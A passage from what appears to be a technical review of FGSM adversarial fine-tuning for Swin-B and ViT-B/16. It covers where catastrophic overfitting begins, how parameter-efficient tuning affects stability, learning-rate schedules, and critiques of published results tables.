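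The new datasets were Caltech256, Stanford Dogs (dog breeds), Oxford Flowers102 (flower species), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with all images resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Fine-tuning lasted 40 epochs on Caltech256 and Dogs and 20 on the others. PGD-7 used a step size of ε/4. The default learning rate was 0.05, cut tenfold after a quarter of the run and again after three quarters, but Zhao and Bagchi tuned it for each setting to make sure the networks converged.

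They tested the networks with PGD-10 and reported the highest robust accuracy on the test images at any point in the run. Besides full fine-tuning, they tried linear probing, BitFit and adapters, which update far fewer weights. Many of their main results are averages over all four methods.

### Results at the usual budgets

These are the peak robust accuracies for full fine-tuning at ε = 8:

| Dataset | Swin-B, PGD-7 | Swin-B, FGSM | ViT-B/16, PGD-7 | ViT-B/16, FGSM |
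|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 50.24% | 50.13% | 46.15% | 45.07% |
| Dogs | 24.48% | 23.82% | 20.85% | 18.47% |
| Flowers | 48.43% | 47.37% | 49.83% | 49.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.08% | 57.60% | 59.42% | 57.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.17% | 35.74% | 35.67% | 33.84% |

FGSM scored lower in all ten comparisons, but only by an average of 0.9 points with Swin-B and 1.7 points with ViT-B/16. Its clean accuracy averaged about a point higher with both networks.

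Zhao and Bagchi tested only Swin-B at ε = 4. With full fine-tuning, the average gap in robust accuracy between FGSM and PGD-7 was less than 0.1 points, and on Dogs FGSM was about two points better (41.25% compared with 39.28%). There is no obvious reason why a weaker training attack would give more robustness, so differences of this size may just be variation between runs.

The averages over all four tuning methods and all five datasets are similar:

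| Network and ε | Change in robust accuracy, FGSM instead of PGD-7 | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, ε = 4 | −0.39 points | +0.35 points |
| Swin-B, ε = 8 | −1.39 points | +1.21 points |
| ViT-B/16, ε = 8 | −1.85 points | +1.27 points |

No large loss hides behind these averages. They cover 60 pairs of runs, and FGSM was never more than 3.2 points behind.

Most of the FGSM-trained networks' robustness must come from the FGSM attacks rather than from pretraining, because full fine-tuning on clean images erases nearly all the pretrained robustness. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned networks from the same collection without any attacks. On Caltech256, Swin-B ended with 0.16% robust accuracy at ε = 8 and ViT-B/16 with 6.41%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.92% and 9.57%.

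Full fine-tuning did poorly on Dogs with either attack. Hua and colleagues had proposed a remedy called robust linear initialization. It first trains only the new classification head, under attack, and then fine-tunes the whole network from there, so that a random head doesn't disturb the pretrained features. Zhao and Bagchi tried this on Dogs at ε = 8, using either attack in each stage:

| Attack for the head | Attack for full fine-tuning | Clean | Robust | Total time |
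|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | PGD-7 | 86.15% | 36.56% | 749 minutes |
| PGD-7 | FGSM | 87.06% | 35.47% | 465 minutes |
| FGSM | PGD-7 | 86.38% | 37.35% | 466 minutes |
| FGSM | FGSM | 88.11% | 35.34% | 182 minutes |

With FGSM in both stages, robust accuracy rose from 23.82% to 35.34%, about one percentage point below the result with PGD-7 in both stages. Full fine-tuning also started at a tenth of the default learning rate, so the better head may not account for the whole gain.

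### Where FGSM fine-tuning collapses

Zhao and Bagchi fully fine-tuned Swin-B on Caltech256 at six budgets to find the limit. Each row shows the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

| ε | PGD-7, clean | PGD-7, robust | FGSM, clean | FGSM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.95% | 72.21% | 83.34% | 72.61% |
| 4 | 81.12% | 64.52% | 82.06% | 63.64% |
| 8 | 76.33% | 50.42% | 77.87% | 50.13% |
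| 12 | 71.58% | 40.90% | 73.98% | 37.67% |
| 16 | 66.38% | 34.45% | 60.13% | 24.45% |
| 24 | 2.94% | 2.94% | 10.67% | 9.10% |

(The paper gives PGD-7's robust accuracy at ε = 8 as 50.24% in one place and 50.42% in another, with the same clean accuracy. Someone probably swapped two digits.)

The training curves show stable runs up to ε = 8 and catastrophic overfitting from ε = 12 upwards. PGD-7 training also failed at ε = 24. Its clean and robust accuracies there are equal and very low, as they would be if the network gave every image the same label.

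The safe range therefore extends to at least twice the pretraining budget of 4 and ends before three times that budget. Robust pretraining at a larger ε might move this limit, and Zhao and Bagchi suggest studying the pretraining budget, among other factors.

### AutoAttack and training time

Zhao and Bagchi also tested the Dogs and Flowers networks with AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD-10, using the same 1,000 random test images each time. They don't say which architecture these results are for, but the accuracies fit Swin-B.

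| Dataset and ε | PGD-7, full fine-tuning | FGSM, full fine-tuning | PGD-7, average of four methods | FGSM, average of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, 4 | 32.4% | 33.3% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Dogs, 8 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Flowers, 4 | 64.6% | 64.9% | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Flowers, 8 | 43.1% | 43.7% | 41.5% | 41.1% |

With 1,000 images, differences of less than a point mean little. The drop from PGD-10 to AutoAttack is more informative. At ε = 8, the fully fine-tuned FGSM networks lost about 3.0 points on Dogs and 3.7 on Flowers, while the PGD-7 networks lost 4.3 and 5.3. If the FGSM networks had been masking their gradients, they should have lost more than the PGD-7 networks. But Dogs and Flowers were among the easier cases for FGSM with Swin-B. FGSM's largest loss in full fine-tuning was on CIFAR-10, which Zhao and Bagchi did not test with AutoAttack.

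The fourfold speedup is an average over the four tuning methods. Full fine-tuning sped up less because updating all the weights takes a larger share of the time. The factor of 3.5 on Caltech256 was typical. On CIFAR-10, FGSM cut the full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 from 12.0 hours to 3.4. On Flowers, which has only 2,040 training images, it saved about 20 minutes, so a developer might prefer to use PGD-7 and not worry about collapse.

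### What a peak can hide

A run that collapses in its last few epochs can still have an excellent peak. In the Caltech256 sweep, for example, the run at ε = 12 collapsed, but its best checkpoint was only 3.2 points behind PGD-7. Some of the gaps at ε = 8 are nearly as large. FGSM was 2.5 points behind with Swin-B on CIFAR-10, 2.4 with ViT-B/16 on Dogs and 2.3 with ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. We can't tell from the peaks alone whether those runs were stable to the end.

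Zhao and Bagchi plot training curves for full fine-tuning on only one combination of network and dataset, Swin-B on Caltech256, where the run at ε = 8 stays robust throughout. They state that all their other runs at ε = 4 and 8 were stable too, but show no full fine-tuning curves for ViT-B/16 or for the other four datasets. The AutoAttack results can't confirm this stability if, as seems likely, they ran the attack on the same best checkpoints.

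An early collapse would be much easier to detect, because the network would have had little time to become robust. The FGSM run at ε = 16 may have collapsed early. Its best checkpoint was ten points less robust than PGD-7's and six points less accurate on clean images, although FGSM usually had the higher clean accuracy at smaller budgets. That checkpoint probably came from early in the run, before the network had finished learning the task. Nothing similar appears at ε = 8, so the peaks rule out early collapses there.

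Short runs also leave less time for a collapse to happen. On CIFAR-10, training from random weights, *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 20 and that starting the perturbation at a random point postponed the collapse to around epoch 70. A 20-epoch run would have missed the second collapse and possibly the first. Epochs also differ in length between datasets. With batches of 128 images, 20 epochs take about 7,800 weight updates on CIFAR-10 but only 320 on Flowers, which is fewer than a single epoch on CIFAR-10. The good result on Flowers is therefore weak evidence of stability.

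Tuning the learning rate raises a similar problem. Zhao and Bagchi don't say how many rates they tried or which ones they kept. If they discarded runs that collapsed at some rates, their results would show that FGSM can be stable at ε = 8, but not that it is stable at every sensible rate.

They also don't report how results vary between random seeds, and seem to have run each setting once. In the experiment on ordinary weights, plain FGSM failed in three of six ViT-B runs at ε = 8. If it failed that often from robust weights, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 0.1%. But if it failed 10% of the time, the chance would be 35%.

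Peak PGD accuracy is still useful to a developer who monitors it during training, as Wong and colleagues did, and keeps the best checkpoint. Without that check, a developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs may end up with a model that has already catastrophically overfit.

### Are the robust weights responsible?

Zhao and Bagchi credit the robust starting weights for the stability. Their main comparison is with a network trained from random weights on Caltech256 at ε = 8. That network ended with almost no robustness to PGD-10 when trained with FGSM but kept its robustness when trained with PGD. However, it was a ResNet-50, because adversarially training a transformer from scratch takes too much computation, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the starting weights.

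Architecture could matter here, since the ViT-Small that Teymourian and colleagues trained from scratch with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 also avoided catastrophic overfitting, with 21.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, that network had barely learned its task. Swin-B and ViT-B/16 both reached about 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after FGSM fine-tuning, so underfitting can't explain their stability.

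A better comparison would fine-tune the same transformer from ordinary weights, which Zhao and Bagchi did not do. Hua and colleagues come closest, but with PGD-7. They fully fine-tuned from ordinary ImageNet weights, from CLIP and from robust weights, chose checkpoints on separate validation images, and measured these robust accuracies under PGD-10 at ε = 8:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary ImageNet weights | CLIP weights | Robust weights |
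|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 45.26% | 51.62% |
| ViT-B/16, Caltech256 | 25.91% | 5.29% | 36.68% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 51.79% | – | 59.12% |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 34.77% | – | 49.13% |

Robust weights gave better results every time, even with an attack that rarely leads to collapse, so a good result from them does not by itself show that they prevent catastrophic overfitting. The benefit varies a lot, though, and was only 1.2 points for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10.

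There is some evidence that robust weights make a single attack step more reliable. Zhao and Bagchi measured the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD-7 perturbations on Caltech256 test images. The perturbations were similar at ε = 4 and 8, but as the budget increased, they became less similar and FGSM became weaker relative to PGD-7. The networks had been trained by linear probing, which changes only the classification head. This suggests that a robustly pretrained network is close to linear within a budget of 8 before full fine-tuning begins, as the local-linearity explanation of the collapse would predict. The same measurement on ordinarily pretrained weights would show whether robust pretraining is the reason.

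### The conflict over ViT-B on CIFAR-10

One setting appears in both fine-tuning studies. With plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Zhao and Bagchi got 57.09% robust accuracy from ViT-B/16, and Salmani and colleagues got an average of 9.93% from ViT-B. Robust starting weights are the obvious explanation for the 47-point gap, but the two setups have many other differences, known or possible:

| | Zhao and Bagchi | Salmani and colleagues |
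|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Robust (ImageNet, PGD-3, ε = 4) | Not named, probably ordinary |
| Patch size | 16 by 16 pixels | Not given |
| Image size | 224 by 224 pixels | Not given |
| Epochs | 20 | 30 |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005 | Not given |
| Learning rate | 0.05 by default, tuned for each setting | Better of two schedules, starting rate for FGSM not given |
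| Batch size | 128 | Not given |
| Runs | Apparently one | Three |
| Checkpoint | Highest robust accuracy on test images | Not stated, probably the last |
| Test attack | PGD-10 | PGD-30-3 |

The test attack probably accounts for a few points at most. Zhao and Bagchi's FGSM networks lost only three or four points when AutoAttack replaced PGD-10 on Dogs and Flowers, and PGD-30-3 is weaker than AutoAttack.

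The choice of checkpoint could matter much more. Salmani and colleagues describe an N-FGSM run in this setting that collapsed in epoch 8, and one of their three N-FGSM seeds scored close to zero. Their scores almost certainly come from the end of training, because a peak score for that seed should have reflected its robustness before the collapse. The two FGSM seeds that ended at zero may also have been robust earlier in training, in which case they would have scored higher in Zhao and Bagchi's tables.

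But even the FGSM seed that didn't collapse reached only about 30%, so the choice of checkpoint can't explain the whole gap. The studies also differ in runs that didn't collapse. Salmani and colleagues got a steady 43.51% with PGD-2, nearly 14 points less than Zhao and Bagchi got with a single step.

The training recipe may account for much of that difference. Two studies fine-tuned the robust ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with PGD-7, but Hua and colleagues measured 51.62% accuracy under PGD-10, while Zhao and Bagchi measured 59.42%. The studies used different optimizers, learning rates and ways of choosing a checkpoint. Together, these choices made a difference of nearly eight points, much more than the 1.2 points that Hua and colleagues gained by switching from ordinary to robust weights.

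Image size is another candidate. An FGSM epoch took Salmani and colleagues about 8 minutes on an NVIDIA P100, and it took Zhao and Bagchi about 10 minutes on an A100, which is a much faster chip. Unless Salmani and colleagues spread each run over several GPUs or used lower numerical precision, they must have done less computation per image, probably with smaller images or fewer patches. The same ε would then mean a different attack in the two studies, because a full perturbation is longer on a larger image. (Neither study says whether the attack came before or after any resizing.)

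Robust weights remain a plausible reason why FGSM didn't collapse early in Zhao and Bagchi's runs, and the similarity between FGSM and PGD-7 perturbations supports this explanation. The comparison with Salmani and colleagues adds little support, because the learning rate, image size or choice of checkpoint could have produced much of the contrast. An experiment to separate the effect of the weights from these factors could train three seeds from ordinary weights and three from robust weights with the same recipe, and report both the best and last checkpoints. This would take about 21 hours on one A100, based on the 3.4 hours that Zhao and Bagchi's FGSM run took on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16.

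## Tuning only part of the network

With robustly pretrained weights, full fine-tuning with FGSM was stable at ε = 8 but collapsed at 12. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including the ones that made the network robust, so training fewer weights should make collapse less likely. It did in Zhao and Bagchi's experiments, and one method never collapsed. But that method is the least able to adapt to new images, and it is useless with ordinary weights.

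### Five ways to train fewer weights

Parameter-efficient methods all train the classification head, but they differ in what they do to the encoder, which is the rest of the network:

- **Linear probing** leaves the encoder as it is.
- **BitFit** trains only the biases, which are the constants that each layer adds to its output.
- **Adapters** are small new layers inside every block. Each one shrinks the vector (to an eighth of its length in these experiments), applies an activation function and expands the result again.
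- **LoRA** keeps each chosen weight matrix M and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, giving M + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. For a 768-by-768 matrix, B and A with an inner dimension of 16 have about 25,000 entries, compared with 590,000 in M.
- **Prompt tuning** adds trainable vectors to the sequence of patches, either before the first block or in every block.

Tuning only part of the network mainly saves storage, since a developer can keep one large encoder and a small set of extra weights for each task. It saves less time because the attack still needs a gradient through the whole encoder. On Caltech256, linear probing took Swin-B about an hour and a half less than full fine-tuning, whichever attack Zhao and Bagchi used. This reduced training time by nearly 40% with FGSM but only 11% with PGD-7.

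### How far each method holds

Zhao and Bagchi repeated their Caltech256 sweep with linear probing, BitFit and adapters, again starting from the robust Swin-B. Accuracies are for the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy under PGD-10.

| Method | ε | PGD-7, clean | PGD-7, robust | FGSM, clean | FGSM, robust | FGSM run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 8 | 85.76% | 53.43% | 86.65% | 52.30% | Stable |
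| Linear probing | 16 | 78.85% | 31.07% | 81.67% | 27.23% | Stable |
| Linear probing | 32 | 71.07% | 10.88% | 79.30% | 5.01% | Stable |
| BitFit | 8 | 83.53% | 57.42% | 84.81% | 55.50% | Stable |
| BitFit | 16 | 71.90% | 35.36% | 79.57% | 24.14% | Stable |
| BitFit | 24 | 62.90% | 23.69% | 71.41% | 9.13% | Failed |
| Adapters | 8 | 83.18% | 57.78% | 86.92% | 56.86% | Stable |
| Adapters | 16 | 76.31% | 37.14% | 71.43% | 26.87% | Collapsed |
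| Adapters | 24 | 63.13% | 25.73% | 7.01% | 5.93% | Collapsed |

Adapters were still stable at ε = 12, where FGSM reached 41.54% robust accuracy and PGD-7 reached 46.06%. Zhao and Bagchi describe the BitFit run at ε = 24 as overfitting in one place and as failing to converge in another. Its best checkpoint classified 71% of clean images correctly, so the run had at least learned the task.

The limit therefore lies between 8 and 12 for full fine-tuning, between 12 and 16 for adapters, and between 16 and 24 for BitFit, while linear probing has no known limit. These results come from one network on one dataset, apparently with one run per setting, so the order of BitFit and adapters is less certain than the difference between linear probing and full fine-tuning.

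Avoiding a collapse did not always produce a more robust network. At ε = 16, the stable BitFit run peaked at 24.14% robust accuracy, below the peaks of the two runs that collapsed (24.45% for full fine-tuning and 26.87% for adapters). However, BitFit's clean accuracy was 8 points higher than that of adapters and 19 points higher than that of full fine-tuning. BitFit would also have been a much better choice for a developer who kept only the last checkpoint, because the other two runs had collapsed by then.

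At ε = 8, where none of the methods collapsed, training fewer weights did not bring FGSM's robust accuracy closer to PGD-7's. Switching from PGD-7 to FGSM lowered Swin-B's robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over the five datasets with linear probing, 1.4 with BitFit and 1.8 with adapters, compared with 0.9 with full fine-tuning.

### A weak attack is not a collapse

At ε = 32, linear probing with FGSM gave less than half the robust accuracy of PGD-7, although the training curves stayed level for all 40 epochs. Zhao and Bagchi attribute the gap to FGSM's perturbations becoming weaker relative to PGD-7's as ε grows, which left the head training on images that were too easy. Its final clean accuracy was 8 points higher than with PGD-7, which is consistent with the head giving up less clean accuracy to resist the attack.

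The two problems need different remedies. Going back to an earlier checkpoint can fix a run that collapses late, but a run that was never very robust needs a better training attack or a smaller budget. BitFit's 11-point gap at ε = 16 probably has the same cause, though Zhao and Bagchi compared the perturbations only for linear probing.

### Why a frozen encoder helps

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights limits how much the features can change, and so keeps the network away from the bad solution that FGSM training can reach. They did not test this, but for linear probing the mathematics supports them. Write h(x) for the features, J for their derivative with respect to the image, W for the weights of the head, p for the predicted probabilities and e for the vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the curvature of the loss in the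 input is

$$\nabla_x^2L=J^\top W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)WJ+\sum_k c_k\,\nabla_x^2h_k(x),\qquad c=W^\top(p-e)$$

The first term can only bend the loss upwards, which is harmless to FGSM because a loss that rises at the start of the step and bends upwards keeps rising. FGSM failed in the earlier sine example because the loss bent downwards. Downward bending can come only from the second term, which contains the curvature of each feature, and freezing the encoder fixes that curvature. Training can still change the coefficients c to increase the head's weight on the more curved features, but it cannot make any feature more curved.

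If the frozen encoder is almost linear within the budget, as the robust Swin-B seems to be at ε = 8, the head would need very large weights to make the loss rise and then fall within that budget. At ε = 32 the encoder is probably far from linear, but equally so from the first epoch to the last, so FGSM would be weak throughout training, with no sudden change.

The other methods give training more control over the encoder's curvature. BitFit doesn't change any weight matrix, but it shifts the inputs to later activation functions and attention layers. Adapters add new nonlinear layers. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, and it collapsed at the smallest budget.

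Zhao and colleagues found that not every restriction on the weights helps in ordinary single-step training. A standard penalty on large weights did not stop the network from losing its robustness late in training. Clipping the weights helped only partly, and the network could collapse again at any point. It seems to matter which weights training can change, as well as how large they get.

Linear probing is also stable because it inherits most of its robustness from the pretrained encoder. When Hua and colleagues trained only the head of the robust Swin-B on Caltech256 without any attacks, the model still had 47.10% robust accuracy at ε = 8. Training the head with PGD-7 raised this to 54.47%, so about six sevenths of the final robustness came from the encoder, and a head trained with a poor attack can't lose much of that. By contrast, BitFit had 0.79% robust accuracy without attacks and adapters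 had 3.90%, so they had to learn nearly all their robustness during fine-tuning.

Tuning only part of the network can lower robust accuracy when the new images are unlike those in ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Swin-B trained with FGSM reached 57.60% robust accuracy with full fine-tuning, 56.21% with adapters and only 32.46% with linear probing.

### Where in the network the collapse begins

If an altered encoder is the problem, it would help to know which layers to protect. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* measured each layer's sensitivity in a convolutional network trained from scratch with RS-FGSM at ε = 16, by adding small random changes to one layer's weights at a time and recording how much the loss changed. Before the collapse, the early layers were the least sensitive. They were the first to become sensitive as the collapse began, and by the end they were the most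 distorted. The largest singular values of their weights, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, had nearly tripled.

In the same paper, deleting the largest 10% of weights in the first five layers of the collapsed network cut FGSM accuracy by 22 points, while deleting small weights there made almost no difference. Deleting large weights from the last layers had less effect. This suggests that the network relied on large weights in its early layers for a shortcut that worked only against FGSM. But PGD accuracy rose only to 2.65% after the 10% cut, so removing the shortcut revealed little underlying robustness.

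Linear probing fits this account well, because it can't change the early layers. BitFit does change them, but it can't enlarge any weight matrix, which might explain why it held up longer than adapters. But if BitFit did collapse at ε = 24, large new weights can't be necessary for collapse.

It is uncertain whether the account applies to transformers. The paper also proposes a training method that perturbs the weights, especially in early layers, to keep shortcuts from forming. On a ViT-Small trained from scratch with plain FGSM at ε = 16, this method raised robust accuracy from zero to 11.79%, but clean accuracy was only 17.85%. Both figures are close to the 10% expected from guessing. Blacksmith's focus on the early blocks doesn't resolve the uncertainty either. A direct test would fine-tune a pretrained transformer with FGSM, freezing the first half of the blocks in one run and the second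 half in another. No published study seems to have done this.

*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) comes closest to choosing layers by measurement. After some ordinary adversarial training, it ranks the layers by the size of the adversarial loss gradient with respect to each layer's weights. It then trains only the top 5% or so, using an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss, and repeats the ranking every ten epochs. In DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, layers 8, 10, 11, 13 and 16 usually ranked highest. Two layers are about 5% of that network, so there must be around 40 or 50 layers in this numbering, which would put all five in the first half. This agrees loosely with the importance of early layers.

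But Gopal and colleagues trained with 20-step PGD, so their results concern robust overfitting and can't show whether selecting layers prevents a single-step collapse. The size of the benefit is also doubtful. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.98% to 71.95%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 49.06% to 53.51%. The resulting 18-point gap between the two attacks suggests gradient masking. Gopal and colleagues rule this out because attack images made with other networks did less damage than those made with the network itself. Their ViT-Small is an exception, with 68.89% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 64.23% on attack images made with DeiT-S.

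### Ordinary weights need more freedom

Linear probing is stable because it leaves the encoder frozen, but for the same reason it can't make the encoder robust. When Hua and colleagues used PGD-7 to train only the head on a standard pretrained encoder, robust accuracy at ε = 8 never exceeded 1.7% on CIFAR-10 or Caltech256. Such a run has almost no robustness to lose, so it can't suffer catastrophic overfitting.

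Methods that tune more of the encoder do better. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ViT-B with ordinary pretraining on CIFAR-10 using PGD-10. Their own method adds LoRA matrices to the patch embedding and head as well as the attention and feed-forward layers, with a trainable normalization step before each one to rescale its input.

| Trained weights | Number | Clean | AutoAttack, ε = 8 |
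|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.15M | 82.83% | 48.26% |
| Patch embedding only | 0.04M | 41.14% | 15.13% |
| Normalization layers only | 0.04M | 35.64% | 20.97% |
| LoRA | 4.72M | 84.11% | 45.13% |
| FullLoRA | 4.85M | 87.16% | 46.97% |

Tuning about 5% of the weights is thus enough to come close to full fine-tuning, at least with a strong attack. In single-step training, a method that can change an ordinary encoder enough to make it robust may also be able to change it enough to cause a collapse. Yuan and colleagues report no FGSM runs that would test this, and Zhao and Bagchi did not test LoRA.

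The gap may exist because the two techniques save different resources. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes single-step attacks as a way to reduce the computation spent on adversarial examples, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as a way to reduce memory use. The experiment that comes closest to combining them is Ghiasvand and colleagues' work on CLIP.

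### When the attack ignores the prompts

Prompt tuning appears to contradict the idea that training fewer weights is safer. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) trained only the patch embedding, the head and prompts added to every block of an ordinarily pretrained ViT-B. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 94.84% clean accuracy and 90.3% under PGD-10, but only 82.49% under FGSM. Lower accuracy under FGSM than under PGD-10 is a typical sign of gradient masking.

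The cause was that the standard attack computed its gradients on the frozen network without the prompts, so both training and testing used perturbations aimed at a different network. Once Eskandar and colleagues included the prompts in the attack, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to 3.04%.

Eskandar and colleagues also tried N-FGSM, which ended with 77.95% clean accuracy and 0.1% under the corrected PGD-10. Standard adversarial training failed almost as badly, so the cause is more likely the prompts missing from the training attack than the use of a single step. Catastrophic overfitting would also produce this pattern, and it remains possible because they don't say how many steps their training attacks took or show the N-FGSM network's robustness during training.

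Training with the corrected attack raised PGD-10 accuracy to about 40%, compared with 53% for full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues, who ran their attacks through the prompts from the start, got 31.4% from ordinary weights with PGD-7 and 54.25% from robust ones. Prompt tuning can therefore produce real robustness, but there is still no clean test of it with a single-step attack.

Another experiment by Eskandar and colleagues shows that the number of trained weights is a poor measure of how freely a network can change during fine-tuning. They trained 96 prompt vectors in each run and varied only their placement. Robust accuracy was 18.34% with all 96 in the first block and 25.17% with eight in each of the twelve blocks.

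### Training the head first

Robust linear initialization, which trains the head on adversarial examples before training the whole network, worked nearly as well with FGSM as with PGD-7 on Stanford Dogs at ε = 8. The difference was smaller at ε = 4, where robust accuracy was 64.56% with FGSM in both stages and 64.64% with PGD-7.

The choice of attack matters little for the first stage because the head inherits most of its robustness. Hua and colleagues fully fine-tuned Swin-B on Caltech256 with PGD-7 and reached 49.13% robust accuracy from a random head, 52.85% from a head trained on clean images and 55.42% from one trained with PGD-7. Training the head on clean images therefore gave more than half of the gain that training it with PGD-7 did.

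Sometimes the second stage isn't worth running. Zhao and Bagchi got 68.99% robust accuracy on Dogs at ε = 4 from linear probing with FGSM alone, over four points more than with the two-stage method. At ε = 8, the second stage added two points. Hua and colleagues offer a way to predict this from training without attacks. The better ordinary linear probing did relative to ordinary full fine-tuning, the better adversarial linear probing tended to do relative to adversarial full fine-tuning (correlation 0.896).

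The first stage, linear probing, should be safe with FGSM because it never collapsed. The second stage is still full fine-tuning. Zhao and Bagchi tried the two stages together only at ε = 4 and 8, where full fine-tuning was already stable when it started from a random head. It is unknown whether starting from a trained head would prevent the collapse at ε = 12.

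## Learning-rate schedules and attack initialization

The learning-rate schedule and the starting point of the attack can both affect whether single-step adversarial fine-tuning collapses. With ordinary pretrained weights, changing only the schedule reduced robust accuracy from 43% to zero for a model trained with one of the attacks. With robust pretrained weights at ε = 8, the attack's starting point made almost no difference.

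### Cyclic and multi-step schedules

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. A multi-step schedule, also called piecewise, holds the rate constant and cuts it by a fixed factor (usually ten) at chosen epochs. A cyclic schedule, as Rice and colleagues define it, raises the rate in a straight line from zero to a peak, then lowers it in a straight line back to zero. For a run of T epochs, the rate r at epoch t is

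$$r_{\text{multi-step}}(t)=r_0\cdot 0.1^{\,n(t)},\qquad r_{\text{cyclic}}(t)=r_{\max}\cdot\begin{cases}t/p & t<p\\ (T-t)/(T-p) & t\ge p\end{cases}$$

where n(t) is the number of cuts so far and p is the epoch of the peak. A multi-step run makes its largest updates at the start, while a cyclic run starts gently and makes them later.

Salmani and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B with the standard attacks under both schedules, using three seeds and budgets of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Their main results use whichever schedule suited each method better, which was multi-step for all the single-step attacks and cyclic for PGD-2. The appendix has the other half of the comparison. These are the robust accuracies under PGD-30-3:

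| Dataset | Training | ε = 8, multi-step | ε = 8, cyclic | Average of five budgets, multi-step | Average of five budgets, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 9.9% | 9.5% | 16.0% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | RS-FGSM | 43.2% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | N-FGSM | 31.4% | 31.5% | 24.8% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2 | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 16.4% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
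| CIFAR-100 | RS-FGSM | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | N-FGSM | 15.6% | 16.9% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | 22.1% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 16.5% |

The schedule had the largest effect on RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, where all three seeds finished near 43.23% robust accuracy with multi-step decay and at 0.0% with the cyclic rate. The counts that follow are again inferred from means and standard deviations. At budgets of 8, 12 and 16 on CIFAR-10, about 23 of 27 single-step runs lost nearly all their robustness under the cyclic schedule, compared with 7 of 27 under the multi-step one. On CIFAR-100, all 18 FGSM and RS-FGSM runs at those budgets ended below 1% with the cyclic rate, while 13 of 18 ended below 3% with multi-step decay.

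Many of the cyclic runs also lost clean accuracy. For RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, clean accuracy was 88.7% with multi-step decay and 38.4% with the cyclic rate, a larger drop than a collapse typically causes in a convolutional network. Even so, robust accuracy was exactly zero in every seed, which points to a collapse, because a network that had merely learned little would normally keep some robustness.

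PGD-2 partly fits the pattern, since the runs that did not collapse were slightly more robust with the cyclic rate. But its only collapse, in one seed on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, also came with that schedule. With multi-step decay, all three seeds finished close to 20.2%. Salmani and colleagues say the appendix schedules are more likely to cause a collapse, which is true of FGSM and RS-FGSM but not of PGD-2.

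### A doubtful exception on CIFAR-100

N-FGSM on CIFAR-100 seems to contradict all this. At ε = 12, it averaged 25.25% with the cyclic rate and 6.38% with multi-step decay.

| ε | N-FGSM, multi-step | N-FGSM, cyclic | PGD-2, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.64 ± 11.08% | 16.85 ± 16.32% | 23.39 ± 0.14% |
| 10 | 12.14 ± 9.18% | 12.11 ± 17.13% | 18.73 ± 0.05% |
| 12 | 6.38 ± 8.68% | 25.25 ± 6.21% | 15.50 ± 0.11% |
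| 14 | 10.29 ± 7.28% | 22.39 ± 4.41% | 13.35 ± 0.08% |
| 16 | 11.69 ± 1.78% | 10.03 ± 7.13% | 11.66 ± 0.10% |

These numbers are hard to believe, because robust accuracy should fall as the perturbation budget grows, yet 25.25% at ε = 12 is higher than any average that Salmani and colleagues report for ViT-B on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8. If the numbers are right, the best schedule depends on the dataset as well as the attack, and N-FGSM beats Blacksmith by a wide margin at ε = 12 and 14.

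The spread across seeds makes the problem worse. At ε = 10, a standard deviation 1.41 times the mean implies that two seeds had zero accuracy and one had about 36%, nearly twice PGD-2's accuracy. At ε = 8, one seed must have reached about 39%. In the multi-step runs, however, the seeds that did not collapse reached accuracies fairly close to PGD-2's.

Gradient masking could explain such high scores, and Salmani and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on these networks to check for it. The scores could also be a mistake in the table. The cyclic results at ε = 12 and 14 are close to those for N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 with multi-step decay (24.19% and 20.84%). Until someone repeats these runs, they are weak evidence that a cyclic rate ever helps.

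### Shape, size or length?

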